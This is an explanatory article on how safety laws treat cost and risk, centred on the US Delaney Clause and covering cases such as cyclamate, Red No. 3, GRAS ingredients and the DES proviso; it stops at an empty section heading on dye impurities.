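# Zero-risk standards and cost-benefit balancing in safety law

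## Five ways a safety law can treat cost

Safety law limits harm from products, workplaces, pollution and machinery. Removing a hazard nearly always means giving up money, a useful product or sometimes protection against a different hazard, and legislatures have treated these costs in very different ways. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, bars food additives that cause cancer, however slight the risk. British law requires employers and plant operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets them weigh the trouble and expense. Other American statutes require enough control to protect health, or as much as an industry can manage.

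Safety laws call for an outright comparison of costs with benefits less often than its prominence in policy debate suggests. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Only Two Statutory Provisions Protecting Health, Safety, and the Environment*, a chart by an American advocacy group, lists two provisions that do. Lave and Romer (1981), in *A Survey of Safety Levels in Federal Regulation*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguished eight frameworks for regulating risk, two of them only proposals at the time. Five kinds of rule are enough to follow most of the legal history.

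### The rules as conditions

Let r be the chance that an exposed person comes to harm, c the cost of removing or reducing the hazard (including the loss of any good the product was doing), and b the benefit of doing so, which is the harm avoided.

A zero-risk standard allows the activity only if r = 0, whatever the values of c and b. Under the Delaney Clause, as Lave and Romer describe it, no gain in the look, taste or convenience of food can justify even the smallest risk of cancer.

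A health-only standard allows the activity if r ≤ L, where L is a level that a legislature or agency judges safe. The standard still ignores cost, but it permits some risk. The legal scholar Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, cites the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which aim to bring the added lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to a pollutant below one in a million.

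A feasibility standard requires the lowest r that an industry can reach, subject to c ≤ K, where K is the most the industry as a whole can bear. The regulator treats cost as a limit and does not compare it with b. American workplace law is the main example, and its standards can be very strict. Keating describes a court upholding a limit on coke-oven emissions that the cleanest plant in operation met only a third of the time. A standard may force individual firms to close so long as the industry survives. Before setting a standard, the regulator must show that the risk is "significant".

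Under ALARP, risk must stay at or below a ceiling, r ≤ U, whatever the cost. Below the ceiling, the operator must take each further precaution unless its cost c is grossly disproportionate to its benefit b, meaning that c exceeds b by a wide margin.

A cost-benefit standard requires a precaution if and only if b > c. To apply it, somebody has to express b and c in the same unit, usually money, and so has to put a price on avoiding a death.

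### Which rules allow a trade

Decision theorists describe these differences by calling rules compensatory or noncompensatory. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) explains that in a compensatory rule, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. In a noncompensatory rule, it can't. Someone who chooses a flat by adding up points for price, light and location is using a compensatory rule, while someone who refuses any flat without a lift, however cheap and sunny, is using a noncompensatory one.

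Some noncompensatory rules are conjunctive: they set a pass mark on certain features and reject whatever falls below it. Others are lexicographic: they rank the criteria, compare options on the top one, and use the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009), writing about how shoppers narrow down long lists of products, also describe mixed rules, in which the shopper eliminates most options with pass marks and then trades off features among the rest.

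Zero-risk and health-only standards are conjunctive, so a hazard must pass on r, and no saving elsewhere can make up for a failure. Feasibility standards are close to lexicographic. In a 1981 case on cotton dust, which Keating quotes, the US Supreme Court held that Congress had placed worker health "above all other considerations" except those that make it unachievable. Cost-benefit analysis is fully compensatory. ALARP combines an absolute ceiling with balancing beneath it, like the mixed rule for shoppers. The Government Analysis Function's guide suggests a similar approach, which sets an absolute minimum on each criterion and eliminates options that miss one before any trade-offs are made.

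A hybrid law leaves open who sets its absolute part. This is currently disputed in Britain. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the Prime Minister, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk, so that regulators would apply ALARP proportionately.

### One additive under all five rules

A hundred million people eat a hypothetical food preservative that gives each of them a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million, so the expected toll is 10 cancers. Taking it off the market would cost $50 million and cause 30 deaths over the same period because more food would spoil. For simplicity, this example assumes that every cancer is fatal.

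The zero-risk standard bans it solely because its risk is not zero, even though the ban kills 20 more people than it saves.

The health-only standard, with its limit at 1 in 1 million, allows the additive, whose risk is a tenth of that. Regulators don't consider the 30 deaths under this standard either, so the good result is luck. If the limit were 1 in 100 million, a figure that US regulators once proposed, the same rule would ban the additive.

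The feasibility standard probably bans it too. Fifty million dollars is 50 cents per consumer, and an industry that feeds 100 million people can bear that. But the standard applies only to significant risks, so if the regulator decides that a risk of 1 in 10 million is not significant, there is no duty to reduce it.

ALARP allows it. The risk is far below any plausible ceiling, and below the ceiling ALARP requires only sensible precautions. Removal isn't one, because it would cost money and cause more deaths than it prevents. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same result. If V is the value of avoiding one death, removal brings a benefit of 10V at a cost of 30V plus $50 million, which isn't worthwhile at any value of V.

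Now drop the spoilage deaths and keep everything else.

| Rule | Additive as described | Same additive, no spoilage deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-risk | Ban | Ban |
| Health-only (limit 1 in 1 million) | Allow | Allow |
| Feasibility | Ban, unless the risk is too small to be significant | Ban, unless the risk is too small to be significant |
| ALARP | Allow | Ban, unless $5 million per cancer avoided is grossly disproportionate |
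| Cost-benefit | Allow | Ban if V is above $5 million |

Keating ranks the cost-benefit, feasibility and health-only standards from most to least tolerant of risk. That order seems right for large risks to a few people, but the right-hand column shows that it can fail for a tiny risk spread over a great many people. With V at $10 million, cost-benefit analysis would ban an additive that the one-in-a-million limit allows, because that limit applies to each person's risk, however many people bear it.

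Sodium nitrite, a salt that preserves bacon and ham and suppresses the bacterium that causes botulism, is a similar case. It reacts with other compounds in meat to form nitrosamines, which are potent carcinogens in animals. Lave and Romer estimate that the main nitrosamine in cooked bacon causes about ten US cancers a year. But careful curing had prevented any botulism deaths from commercially cured meat for decades. When they applied their frameworks to nitrite, the no-risk and technology-based rules both required a ban, while every rule that took into account botulism deaths or the value of cured meat allowed limited amounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hesitated, then proposed limiting nitrite to the lowest level that still protected against botulism and phasing it out if satisfactory substitutes appeared.

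Lave and Romer list a separate framework for this situation, "risk-risk" analysis, which compares effects on health and leaves out money. The FDA had proposed it because the Delaney Clause appeared to require actions that would cause more deaths than they prevented. Risk-risk analysis settles the case of the invented additive by comparing 10 deaths with 30, but it can't settle the case of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because nobody had demonstrated a health benefit to weigh against the risk.

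### The argument over leaving cost out

Economists object to the first three rules because spending another dollar on precaution makes society poorer if it prevents less than a dollar of harm, and the same money could often save more lives elsewhere. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) quotes Cass Sunstein's view that evidence-based regulation is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits.

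Keating's own answer, in the 2003 article, is based on fairness between people. A person may sensibly accept a small risk of death for a pleasure, because the same person gets the pleasure and bears the risk. But when a regulator adds up benefits across a population, enough small conveniences can outweigh a few deaths. Money can't compensate the people who die, so the risk has to be fair when it is imposed. Keating concludes that a risk of devastating injury needs a justification of comparable weight, such as preventing a comparable harm. Ordinary driving meets this standard because nearly everyone benefits from it and everyone shares the danger.

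This is a serious defence of health-only and feasibility rules, but it doesn't justify the zero-risk ban on the preservative. Thirty deaths from spoiled food are the sort of comparable harm that can be weighed under Keating's principle, so the objection to the ban holds even if one refuses to put a price on life.

### How regulators estimate the risk

Every rule except the zero-risk standard needs a number for r. Nobody can observe r for most carcinogens, so it has to be estimated, a practice called quantitative risk assessment. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* reports that the FDA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to adopt systematic methods for carcinogens in the mid-1970s.

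The starting point is usually an animal test. A typical experiment feeds a chemical to groups of about 50 rats or mice, and groups that size can reveal only large effects. If none of the 50 untreated animals develops a tumour, five of the 50 treated animals, or one in ten, must develop one for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Experimenters therefore use high doses and then estimate the risk at lower ones.

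*Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* reworks a real case. Mice ate the additive as 0.05, 0.15 or 0.45 per cent of their diet, and 12.1, 44.4 and 58.8 per cent of them developed growths in the forestomach. None of the untreated mice did. Even the lowest dose was high, at 500 parts per million of the diet. One common method of estimating a "virtually safe dose" from such results is to divide the dose that gives tumours to half the animals by 50,000. This assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so a risk of one in two becomes one in 100,000.

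The straight line is the linear no-threshold model, r = q × d, where d is the dose and q is a constant for the substance. In this model, halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero brings it to zero. In a threshold model, the body copes with doses below some level d₀, and r = 0 there. Animal data at high doses rarely show which model is right. For saccharin, Lave and Romer report that plausible models gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of up to ten million, and that the linear model implied up to several thousand cancers a year. Extrapolating from rats to people requires further guesswork.

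Studies of radiation provide the best human evidence on the question but have not settled it. The main source is the long follow-up of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* lists the bodies whose evaluations support the linear model for radiation protection, including the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the UN's scientific committee on radiation. It also shows how weak the evidence becomes at low doses. One analysis of the survivors found a significant excess of solid cancers below 100 millisieverts (natural background gives people about 2.4 a year). A later analysis, which grouped survivors by dose, found a significant excess among women at 125 to 175 milligrays, a nearly equivalent unit, but no significant excess among men below 300.

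*Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports a 2018 summary of key low-dose studies that classed 17 per cent as strong support for the linear model, 21 per cent as moderate, 31 per cent as weak to moderate, 14 per cent as inconclusive and 17 per cent as no support. Defenders value the model partly because it is cautious and easy to apply. Opponents answer that caution also harms people. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine, whose position appears in *Risk and Safety in Radiographic Utilization*, fears that patients will avoid useful scans because of a danger no one has reliably shown. None of this evidence rules out the small effect that the linear model predicts at such doses.

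Under most safety laws, the dispute over whether a substance has a safe threshold dose affects the size of the risk r. Under a zero-risk standard, it determines whether any amount of the substance can pass. If there is a threshold, a small enough dose can carry no risk and pass, but if risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, even a single molecule fails.

### One in a million, and the trouble with zero

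Scientists saw early that regulators would need a number other than zero. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that nobody can determine a safe dose without first defining a permissible risk, "no matter how small". They used 1 in 100 million as an example of "virtual safety" and acknowledged that such a definition is arbitrary. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of carcinogenic drugs in meat, but moved to 1 in 1 million after commenters called it unnecessarily conservative. In a 1979 notice, quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, the agency explained that the stricter level had been "unduly limiting" without much gain to public health.

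The figure spread from there. Kelly (1991) traced its use in cleaning up hazardous waste sites and found no agency that could document where it came from. She concluded that the FDA had picked it arbitrarily to mean "essentially zero". Agencies also differ in how strictly they apply it. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, the EPA's policy after a 1987 court decision was that a risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, with a target of 1 in 1 million for the greatest number of people.

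A rule that requires zero has no such number, so in practice zero has meant any amount too small for a laboratory to detect. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health made this explicit in 1976, when it called for "no detectable exposure levels" for proven carcinogens. This works tolerably while instruments are crude, but they have improved. According to the food-law scholar Merrill, the smallest amount a chemist could detect in 1958 was 50 parts per million; by the time he wrote, chemists could detect parts per trillion. For scale, one part per million is equivalent to ten bricks in the Empire State Building, according to the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety.

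Detection limits fell from 50 parts per million to one part per trillion, a factor of 50 million. Suppose a residue at the old limit carried a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100. Under the linear model, the same residue at one part per trillion carries a risk of 1 in 5 billion, but a zero-risk standard treats the two alike. A food that passed in 1958 could fail twenty years later because detection had improved, even though the recipe, the law and the danger were unchanged. Francis (1992), a food scientist, thought this had made the Delaney Clause "hopelessly obsolete" and wanted Congress to replace it with an exemption for trivial amounts.

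## How the Delaney Clause turns a cancer finding into a ban

The Delaney Clause, part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, provides that "no additive shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to ..." (U.S. Code, 2013). The finding may rest on cancer in people or animals that ate the additive, or on other tests that are "appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives". The FDA may approve only safe additives, so this finding bars approval.

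### What the words cover

The legal meaning of "additive" is narrower than the word suggests. According to Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, a food additive is a substance whose intended use makes it part of a food, or may reasonably be expected to, unless experts generally recognise it as safe. The definition excludes pesticides on raw crops, drugs given to livestock, and substances that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture had approved before 1958. The clause does not cover nitrite in cured meat, because of the exclusion for earlier approvals, or carcinogens that a food contains naturally, because nobody added them.

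The statute does not say who must make the finding that a substance causes cancer, but by undisputed tradition the FDA's commissioner does. To support that finding, pathologists examine tissue from hundreds of animals, decide which lesions are tumours and which tumours are malignant, and compare the rates in dosed and undosed groups. Congress did not say whether a positive result in one sex of one species is enough, whether benign tumours count, or how strong the statistical evidence must be. The FDA can also disregard a study that it considers incomplete or dishonest.

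Congress added the word "appropriate" to meet an objection from Marion Folsom, Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the FDA's parent department. Delaney's first draft would have barred any chemical that gave animals cancer in any test. Folsom pointed out that scientists could produce tumours by injecting animals with sugar, olive oil or cottonseed oil. "Appropriate" lets the FDA ignore such experiments, but it applies only to tests other than feeding. If animals develop cancer after eating an additive, the FDA can reject the study for being badly done, but not for using doses larger than people would ever eat.

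The Delaney Clause does not mention dose because Congress wrote it as an exception to a general standard that already deals with dose. Under the general standard, the FDA needs a reasonable certainty that an additive will do no harm, and it must consider how much of the additive people will eat, its cumulative effect in the diet, and the usual safety factors. Merrill points out that the general standard sets a goal and leaves the method to the agency's judgement, while the clause prescribes what the agency must conclude from one particular scientific finding. The clause also leaves no room to ask whether an animal result applies to humans, because the words "man or animal" make a rat's cancer count as much as a person's. Neither the clause nor the general standard mentions benefit.

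Congress enacted three versions of the rule. The 1958 clause covers food additives. The 1960 clause covers colours and has a separate test for colours that people don't swallow, such as those in skin creams. In 1962 Congress loosened the rule for drugs in animal feed to allow a carcinogenic drug if it does not harm the animals and approved methods find no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Congress moved the animal-drug rule into its own section of the law in 1968.

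### Why Congress wrote it

James Delaney, a New York Democrat, chaired a House committee that investigated chemicals in food from 1950 to 1952. The National Cancer Institute told the committee that many compounds caused cancer in animals, and it wanted new chemicals tested in several species before they were approved for food. The committee asked for legislation, and Congress responded with a pesticide law in 1954, which weighed consumers' safety against the need for an adequate food supply, and an additives law in 1958, which contained the Delaney Clause.

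The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) attributes the difference partly to how legislators saw pesticides and additives. One member of Delaney's committee wrote that farmers used pesticides "from necessity and not by choice". Some witnesses thought many additives were optional, used to make food look better or cost less to produce. Banning a few optional chemicals outright seemed a small loss, and Congress had reason to expect that the ban would cover only a few. In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who favoured a ban, could name only four direct additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as likely targets.

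The scientists who testified disagreed about whether a carcinogen could have a safe dose. William Smith of the Sloan-Kettering Institute said that nobody could establish one with confidence. Francis Ray of the University of Florida thought some carcinogens might have a safe dose, but wanted Congress to assume "at least tentatively" that none did. Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist at the University of Michigan, replied that every substance, including carcinogens, has a dose with no effect, and that the law should leave officials room for judgment. None of them had a usable method for estimating low-dose risk. Mantel and Bryan published theirs three years after the clause became law. Given that gap, Ray's position was sensible, but he presented it as provisional and the statute did not.

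Delaney also distrusted the FDA. In 1955 it had allowed one part per million of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, on certain crops after an expert committee advised that this would pose no hazard. Delaney told the House hearings that the decision had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked". The committee had also recommended more feeding studies, and after seeing the results the FDA revoked the allowance in December 1958, which helped his argument.

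The FDA opposed the clause. Commissioner George Larrick told the committee that he saw no more reason to single out cancer than many other disorders, and that HEW's bill would already keep out additives that caused cancer in people under the proposed conditions of use. The committee agreed and reported a bill without the clause on 28 July 1958, but the bill included it by 13 August. According to the National Research Council, the committee apparently made the last-minute change to win Delaney's support. HEW withdrew its objection and supplied the final wording. Congressman A. L. Miller, who had sponsored the pesticide law, warned that the clause "would be impossible to administer".

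The Senate committee reported that the bill "reads and means the same with or without" the Delaney Clause, and added that the FDA agreed. Merrill finds this hard to believe, and he is probably right. If the clause was redundant, it's odd that Delaney fought for it, and odder that two years later HEW asked Congress to adopt the same clause for colours.

By then HEW had a different secretary, Arthur Flemming, who gave the fullest official defence of the rule. He told the House that "no one knows how to set a safe tolerance" for substances that cause cancer in animals. He accepted that scientists needed judgement to decide whether a chemical caused cancer, and said that one unexplained tumour would not be enough, but he thought the agency's discretion should end there. If research ever identified a safe dose, HEW would ask Congress for authority to use it, so that elected representatives could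 examine the evidence.

### Cranberries and cyclamate

Flemming's conviction may have come partly from a scare over contaminated cranberries. On 9 November 1959, less than three weeks before Thanksgiving, he announced that two shipments from Oregon and Washington had tested positive for aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid cancer in rats. He advised shoppers not to buy cranberries if they could not tell where they came from. Sales of fresh cranberries fell by 73 per cent. Government chemists eventually cleared 99 per cent of the crop, but growers lost more than $40 million, and in 1962 the Department of Agriculture paid $8 million in compensation.

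The Delaney Clause did not apply here, although people often tell this as a Delaney Clause story. A weedkiller on a raw berry is a pesticide residue, which the definition of "food additive" excludes. Under the pesticide law that did apply, officials set a maximum residue, called a tolerance, after considering the food supply as well as health, and any food with a residue that had no tolerance was illegal (Bauer, 1997, *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*). Federal approval covered aminotriazole only for use after the harvest, when it would leave no residue on the fruit, and the FDA had set no tolerance for it. Although the law allowed balancing, the berries were illegal because the agency had not agreed to any residue of a carcinogen.

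In August 1959 the Senate passed the colour bill without a ban on carcinogens. When the House held hearings in early 1960, Flemming was the most vigorous supporter of a ban. Merrill suggests that the cranberry affair, together with residues of the hormone drug DES in poultry, had strengthened his view.

The ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener popular in diet drinks, was a more direct use of the clause. For years the FDA listed cyclamate as generally recognised as safe, so it was not legally an additive and the clause did not apply. In 1969 some rats fed large daily doses of a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. That October the HEW secretary, Robert Finch, took cyclamate off the list, which made it an additive, and cited the Delaney Clause as the reason it had to be banned.

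The evidence was thin, and it could not show which sweetener was responsible because the rats had eaten two at once. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1985 that the evidence did not show cyclamate to be carcinogenic by itself. The Delaney Clause had started the ban, but by then the ban rested on the general safety standard. In 1980 the FDA had refused the manufacturer's petition to bring cyclamate back because the company had not proved it safe under that standard. Saccharin, the other sweetener in the mixture, came under the clause a few years later, with a different result.

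Merrill counts only four times up to 1988 that the FDA relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. Companies seldom asked for approval of chemicals they knew to be carcinogenic, and laboratories had not thoroughly tested most of the older ingredients. More testing identified more carcinogens. The biochemist Bruce Ames pointed out in 1984 that the National Cancer Institute had judged about 60 per cent of some 200 chemicals carcinogenic, although it may have chosen chemicals that were already under suspicion.

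### The flavourings of 2018

In 2018 the FDA withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings after environmental and consumer groups petitioned it. Rodents had developed cancer after eating them at very high doses. *Food Additive Reform*, a Food and Drug Law Institute article that argues for repeal, describes how the agency published detailed risk assessments showing no danger to public health, then said the clause required it to act anyway. Foods that naturally contain the same chemicals stayed on sale.

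The FDA used the occasion to settle its reading of the clause. Once a study finds that an additive induces cancer, the agency may not call it safe, "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer" or how the chemical causes the tumours. Six years later it applied that reading to a much better-known product.

### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, colours sweets, cakes, icings and some medicines. The government first listed it for use in food in 1907. After the 1960 colour law, the dye went onto a provisional list, which let old colours stay on the market while manufacturers tested them. In 1969 the FDA permanently listed it for food and swallowed drugs, but its uses in cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin stayed on the provisional list.

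The damaging evidence came from two long feeding studies in rats, which Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. At the highest dose the dye made up 4 per cent of the diet, and male rats developed thyroid tumours. The likely explanation, according to the FDA's order in the Federal Register (2025), is that the dye raises the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, which makes thyroid cells multiply, and the overgrown tissue can turn into tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to this process than people are, and studies in people have found no consistent effect on the hormone. Researchers found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs.

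In 1990 the FDA relied on the rat tumours when it declined to extend the provisional listing of Red No. 3, which ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin. Banning it in food would have required revoking a permanent listing, which the agency did not do, so the dye remained legal in American sweets for the next 35 years.

In 2022 the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest and twenty other organisations petitioned the FDA to revoke the dye's food and drug listings. The law firm Haynes Boone's alert *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025) notes that by the time the agency acted, it had been widely criticised for slowness and California had banned the dye.

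Opponents of revocation argued that the science had advanced since 1990, that the dye does not damage DNA, that people eat too little for it to matter, and that the rat result does not apply to humans. In its January 2025 order, the FDA agreed with nearly all of this. It estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, compared with 35.8 for the dose that had no effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. (The FDA called this a 210-fold margin, though those two figures give about 143.) It also concluded that the dye meets the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but it revoked the listings "as a matter of law" because male rats had developed cancer.

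In a single order, the FDA found Red No. 3 safe under the general standard and deemed it unsafe under the Delaney Clause. The old claim that the clause added nothing to the general standard is therefore wrong, at least for this dye.

The dye makers' trade association, IACM (2025), responded the same day by quoting the FDA's statement that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats "does not occur in humans". The order is a little more guarded, describing the rat tumours as "of limited relevance to humans" and stating that nobody has established the exact mechanism.

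In October 2026, federal law still permits Red No. 3 in food, but the order ends the food listing on 15 January 2027 and the listing for swallowed drugs on 18 January 2028. Food coloured with certified dye before the 2027 deadline remains legal afterwards. California's food ban begins two weeks before the federal one.

### Where the discretion goes

Supporters of the clause value its rigidity. An agency that can weigh risks can also give way to an industry or trust experts who turn out to be wrong, and Aramite is a fair example of the second. Under the clause, a commissioner cannot grant an exception for a popular product that has a positive cancer test. Red No. 3 supports this argument in one respect, because the FDA plainly thought the dye harmless but still had to remove it when consumer groups pressed the issue.

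But the clause takes effect only when the FDA finds that an additive induces cancer, and the agency has much discretion in making that finding. It chooses the criteria for reading tissue slides and the threshold for statistical significance. Merrill guesses that it has been readier to see cancer in tests of new additives than in tests of familiar ones, and some observers think it has been slow to call any additive a carcinogen. In 1987, the government defended two other dyes in court by arguing that they did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even though they had given test animals cancer.

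The FDA can also put off a ban that the clause requires. It had concluded by 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, but nobody forced it to apply that conclusion to food until a petition arrived 32 years later. Much of the clause's effect in this case depended on the right of any outsider to file a petition.

The rule still limits the reasons an official can give. The commissioner may say that a study was badly run, a claim that toxicologists elsewhere can check, but not that people enjoy the product or that the risk is small. The whole policy decision therefore depends on a technical judgement about rats. This gives anyone who cares about the outcome a reason to try to influence that judgement.

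In the Red No. 3 proceeding, one commenter asked the FDA to refer the matter to an advisory committee, which the law provides for when a question under the clause calls for scientific judgement. The FDA refused, saying that its finding had not required any. That position is defensible because the finding rested on two feeding studies that the agency considered well designed and whose central result it saw no real reason to doubt, but it would have been much harder to defend for cyclamate.

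## Definitions and detection limits that narrowed the ban

The Red No. 3 order shows how little discretion the FDA has once it finds that an additive causes cancer, but most of what people eat is never subject to such a finding. Since 1958, Congress, the FDA and the courts have each excluded substances from the terms "additive" and "found to induce cancer" without changing the wording.

### Ingredients that are not legally additives

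In 1958 Congress exempted ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), so that the FDA would not spend its time reviewing ingredients such as vinegar and baking soda. Jennifer Pomeranz, a public health policy researcher at New York University, says in Undark's *Why Food Additives May Not Be FDA Reviewed* that the vast majority of new ingredients now reach the market through this exemption, and that most of them are industrial products. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient is GRAS, rely on unpublished studies, and start selling without telling the FDA. Pomeranz thinks "probably thousands" of ingredients are unknown to the FDA, but this is a guess, and nobody can estimate the number much better while companies have no duty to report.

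GRAS status does not permanently protect a known carcinogen, as the cyclamate ban showed. The exemption matters because it changes who checks whether an ingredient causes cancer. The maker of an additive must satisfy the FDA before selling it, while the maker of a GRAS ingredient must satisfy a panel that it may have chosen. According to Pomeranz, studies of these panels found that every member had a financial tie to industry or some other conflict of interest. The Consumer Brands Association, a trade group, responds that manufacturers follow "rigorous safety protocols".

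Outsiders can petition the FDA about a GRAS ingredient, but only if they know it exists, and they may wait a long time. Campaigners petitioned against partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, in 2004 and 2009. The FDA proposed to revoke the oils' GRAS status in 2013, and the change took full effect in 2023. The Delaney Clause would not have sped up the process, because the danger was heart disease, not cancer.

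The exclusion for substances that the government approved before 1958, such as nitrite in cured meat, holds even after a cancer finding. No new substances can join this group, because the approval must predate that year.

A substance can also stay in food for decades because the FDA has not made a cancer finding, as with the preservative BHA. The FDA listed BHA as GRAS in 1958 and approved it as an additive in 1961. A 1990 petition argued that BHA had caused tumours in the forestomachs of test animals, and the US National Toxicology Program has included it in its *Report on Carcinogens* since 1991. According to Mondaq (2026), the FDA responded to the petition by questioning whether the tumours were relevant to humans. It could raise that question because it had made no cancer finding of its own. The FDA opened a full reassessment of BHA in February 2026.

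On 1 December 2025 the FDA sent the White House budget office a proposed rule that, according to Mondaq, would require companies to notify the FDA of every substance they have declared GRAS, which is now voluntary. The rule would give outsiders something to challenge, but Pomeranz asks what would happen to the ingredients already in food and who would pay for the reviews. She suggests a fee on companies, like the one drug makers pay.

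Exempting vinegar from the 1958 safety review was sensible. Letting a manufacturer decide in private that a new industrial chemical belongs in the same class looks much more like avoidance, although the manufacturer avoids the entire review, not just the cancer rule.

### "No residue" in meat

The 1962 exception for animal drugs is usually called the DES proviso, after diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to livestock. The drug causes cancer, but it passes quickly through an animal and may leave no detectable residue in the meat. Even Arthur Flemming, who had defended the clause firmly, thought the clause needlessly strict in this case, and he proposed the exception in 1960. His successor, Abraham Ribicoff, promised that the basic principle of the clause "would remain unimpaired".

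The original Delaney Clause applied whenever someone added a carcinogen to food. Under the proviso for animal drugs, as Merrill put it, the critical question became whether anyone could detect the residue. A drug might leave traces too small for the approved test to measure and still be exempt. Representative Leonor Sullivan told the House that this had already happened, and that the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from sale after better tests found residues in the skin. She moved to delete the proviso and lost on a voice vote.

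Drug companies had the opposite worry, that they would lose an approval each time instruments improved. Flemming assured them that his department did not intend a "never-ending search for more and more delicate methods". The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Justice Department opinion, reviews this history and shows that Congress never specified how sensitive a test had to be.

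For a time the FDA held that it should generally use the best test available. It later based the choice of test on the size of the risk. It started with the amount of residue in the whole diet that would add no significant cancer risk, which it had come to define as a lifetime risk of about one in a million. Then it worked out how much of each food people eat and used that to calculate how much residue each kind of meat could contain without pushing the total over the limit. Companies seeking approval had to supply a test that could reliably measure residues at that level.

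Suppose that one part per billion of a drug in the total diet carries the one-in-a-million risk, and that the drug turns up only in beef, which makes up a fifth of the diet. Beef could then contain five parts per billion, and the company would need a test that reliably measured that amount. The FDA's regulations set this requirement for the test and also defined any amount under the limit as "no residue". Even if the test measured four parts per billion in the beef, the FDA would declare that the beef had none.

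In December 1994 the FDA's parent department and the EPA asked the Justice Department whether the FDA could do this. Christopher Schroeder, who signed the reply, accepted most of the scheme. He agreed that the FDA could reject a test for being too crude to detect a significant risk. Judging tests this way could not weaken the ban, because a drug with no approved test stays prohibited. The FDA also did not have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever one appeared. But in his view, if an approved test detected any residue, the proviso did not apply and the Delaney Clause did, because Congress had written that "no residue" will be found and he thought those words had only one meaning.

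The practical effect was smaller than it sounds. In the example above, the FDA could approve a test that cannot measure less than five parts per billion, and beef with four would pass lawfully. Schroeder conceded in a footnote that the consequences "might well be indistinguishable" from those of the scheme he had rejected, but answered that an agency must still follow the steps Congress laid down. He was right about the statute's wording, but his reading gives a drug company a reason not to supply a more sensitive test than the FDA demands, since such a test could only find residues that would make the company lose its approval.

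Outsiders had little say in these decisions. The proviso exempts regulations that approve tests from the objection, hearing and court review procedures that govern other food-additive decisions. The 1995 correction came because two agencies consulted government lawyers.

Tying the test to risk was good science, because a more sensitive instrument alone could no longer make a drug illegal. That reasoning does not justify the FDA's definition of "no residue", because the agency was using it to call a measured amount zero.

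### Traces from packaging

The definition of an additive also covers chemicals that nobody wants in food. Merrill gives an estimate of up to 10,000 substances in packaging, machinery and cleaning compounds that can get into food in small amounts. With sensitive enough instruments, chemists could probably find traces of almost any packaging in the food it holds.

The leading case concerned plastic drinks bottles made with acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed test animals and could pass into the drink. The FDA ruled that acrylonitrile was a food additive and refused to allow the bottles. Monsanto, the manufacturer, sued. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the decision back to the FDA. It held that the Commissioner may treat migration into food as "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns". The court based this power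 on an agency's general discretion over "de minimis situations", meaning matters too trivial to regulate.

The court let the FDA use this discretion before reaching the Delaney Clause. If the FDA decides that too little of a chemical reaches the food for it to count as an additive, it never has to ask whether the chemical causes cancer. The passage doesn't limit this discretion to harmless chemicals, and the FDA soon used it to justify leaving carcinogenic impurities in dyes.

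The FDA was more careful with packaging. Its 1995 "threshold of regulation" rule lets a company skip the usual approval if a substance will make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. That is 1.5 micrograms a day, assuming that people consume about three kilograms of food and drink. The rule excludes any substance known to cause cancer in people or animals, and any whose chemical structure suggests that it might. It allows a carcinogenic impurity in a substance if the impurity is weak enough, as measured by the daily dose that gives tumours to half the test animals.

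The limit had to work for chemicals that nobody had tested, so the FDA looked at how potent known carcinogens were in animals and chose a level at which an untested chemical would probably pose a very small risk even if it later proved to be a carcinogen. Manufacturers did not need to run a cancer study for every glue and gasket. The public could comment on the rule before the FDA adopted it, but the FDA grants individual exemptions at a company's request and lists them publicly afterward.

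The rule does not seem to evade the clause, because the clause applies to substances found to cause cancer and the rule covers substances without such a finding. A known carcinogen does not qualify under the rule, even if it reaches food at a tenth of the limit.

### Impurities in dyes

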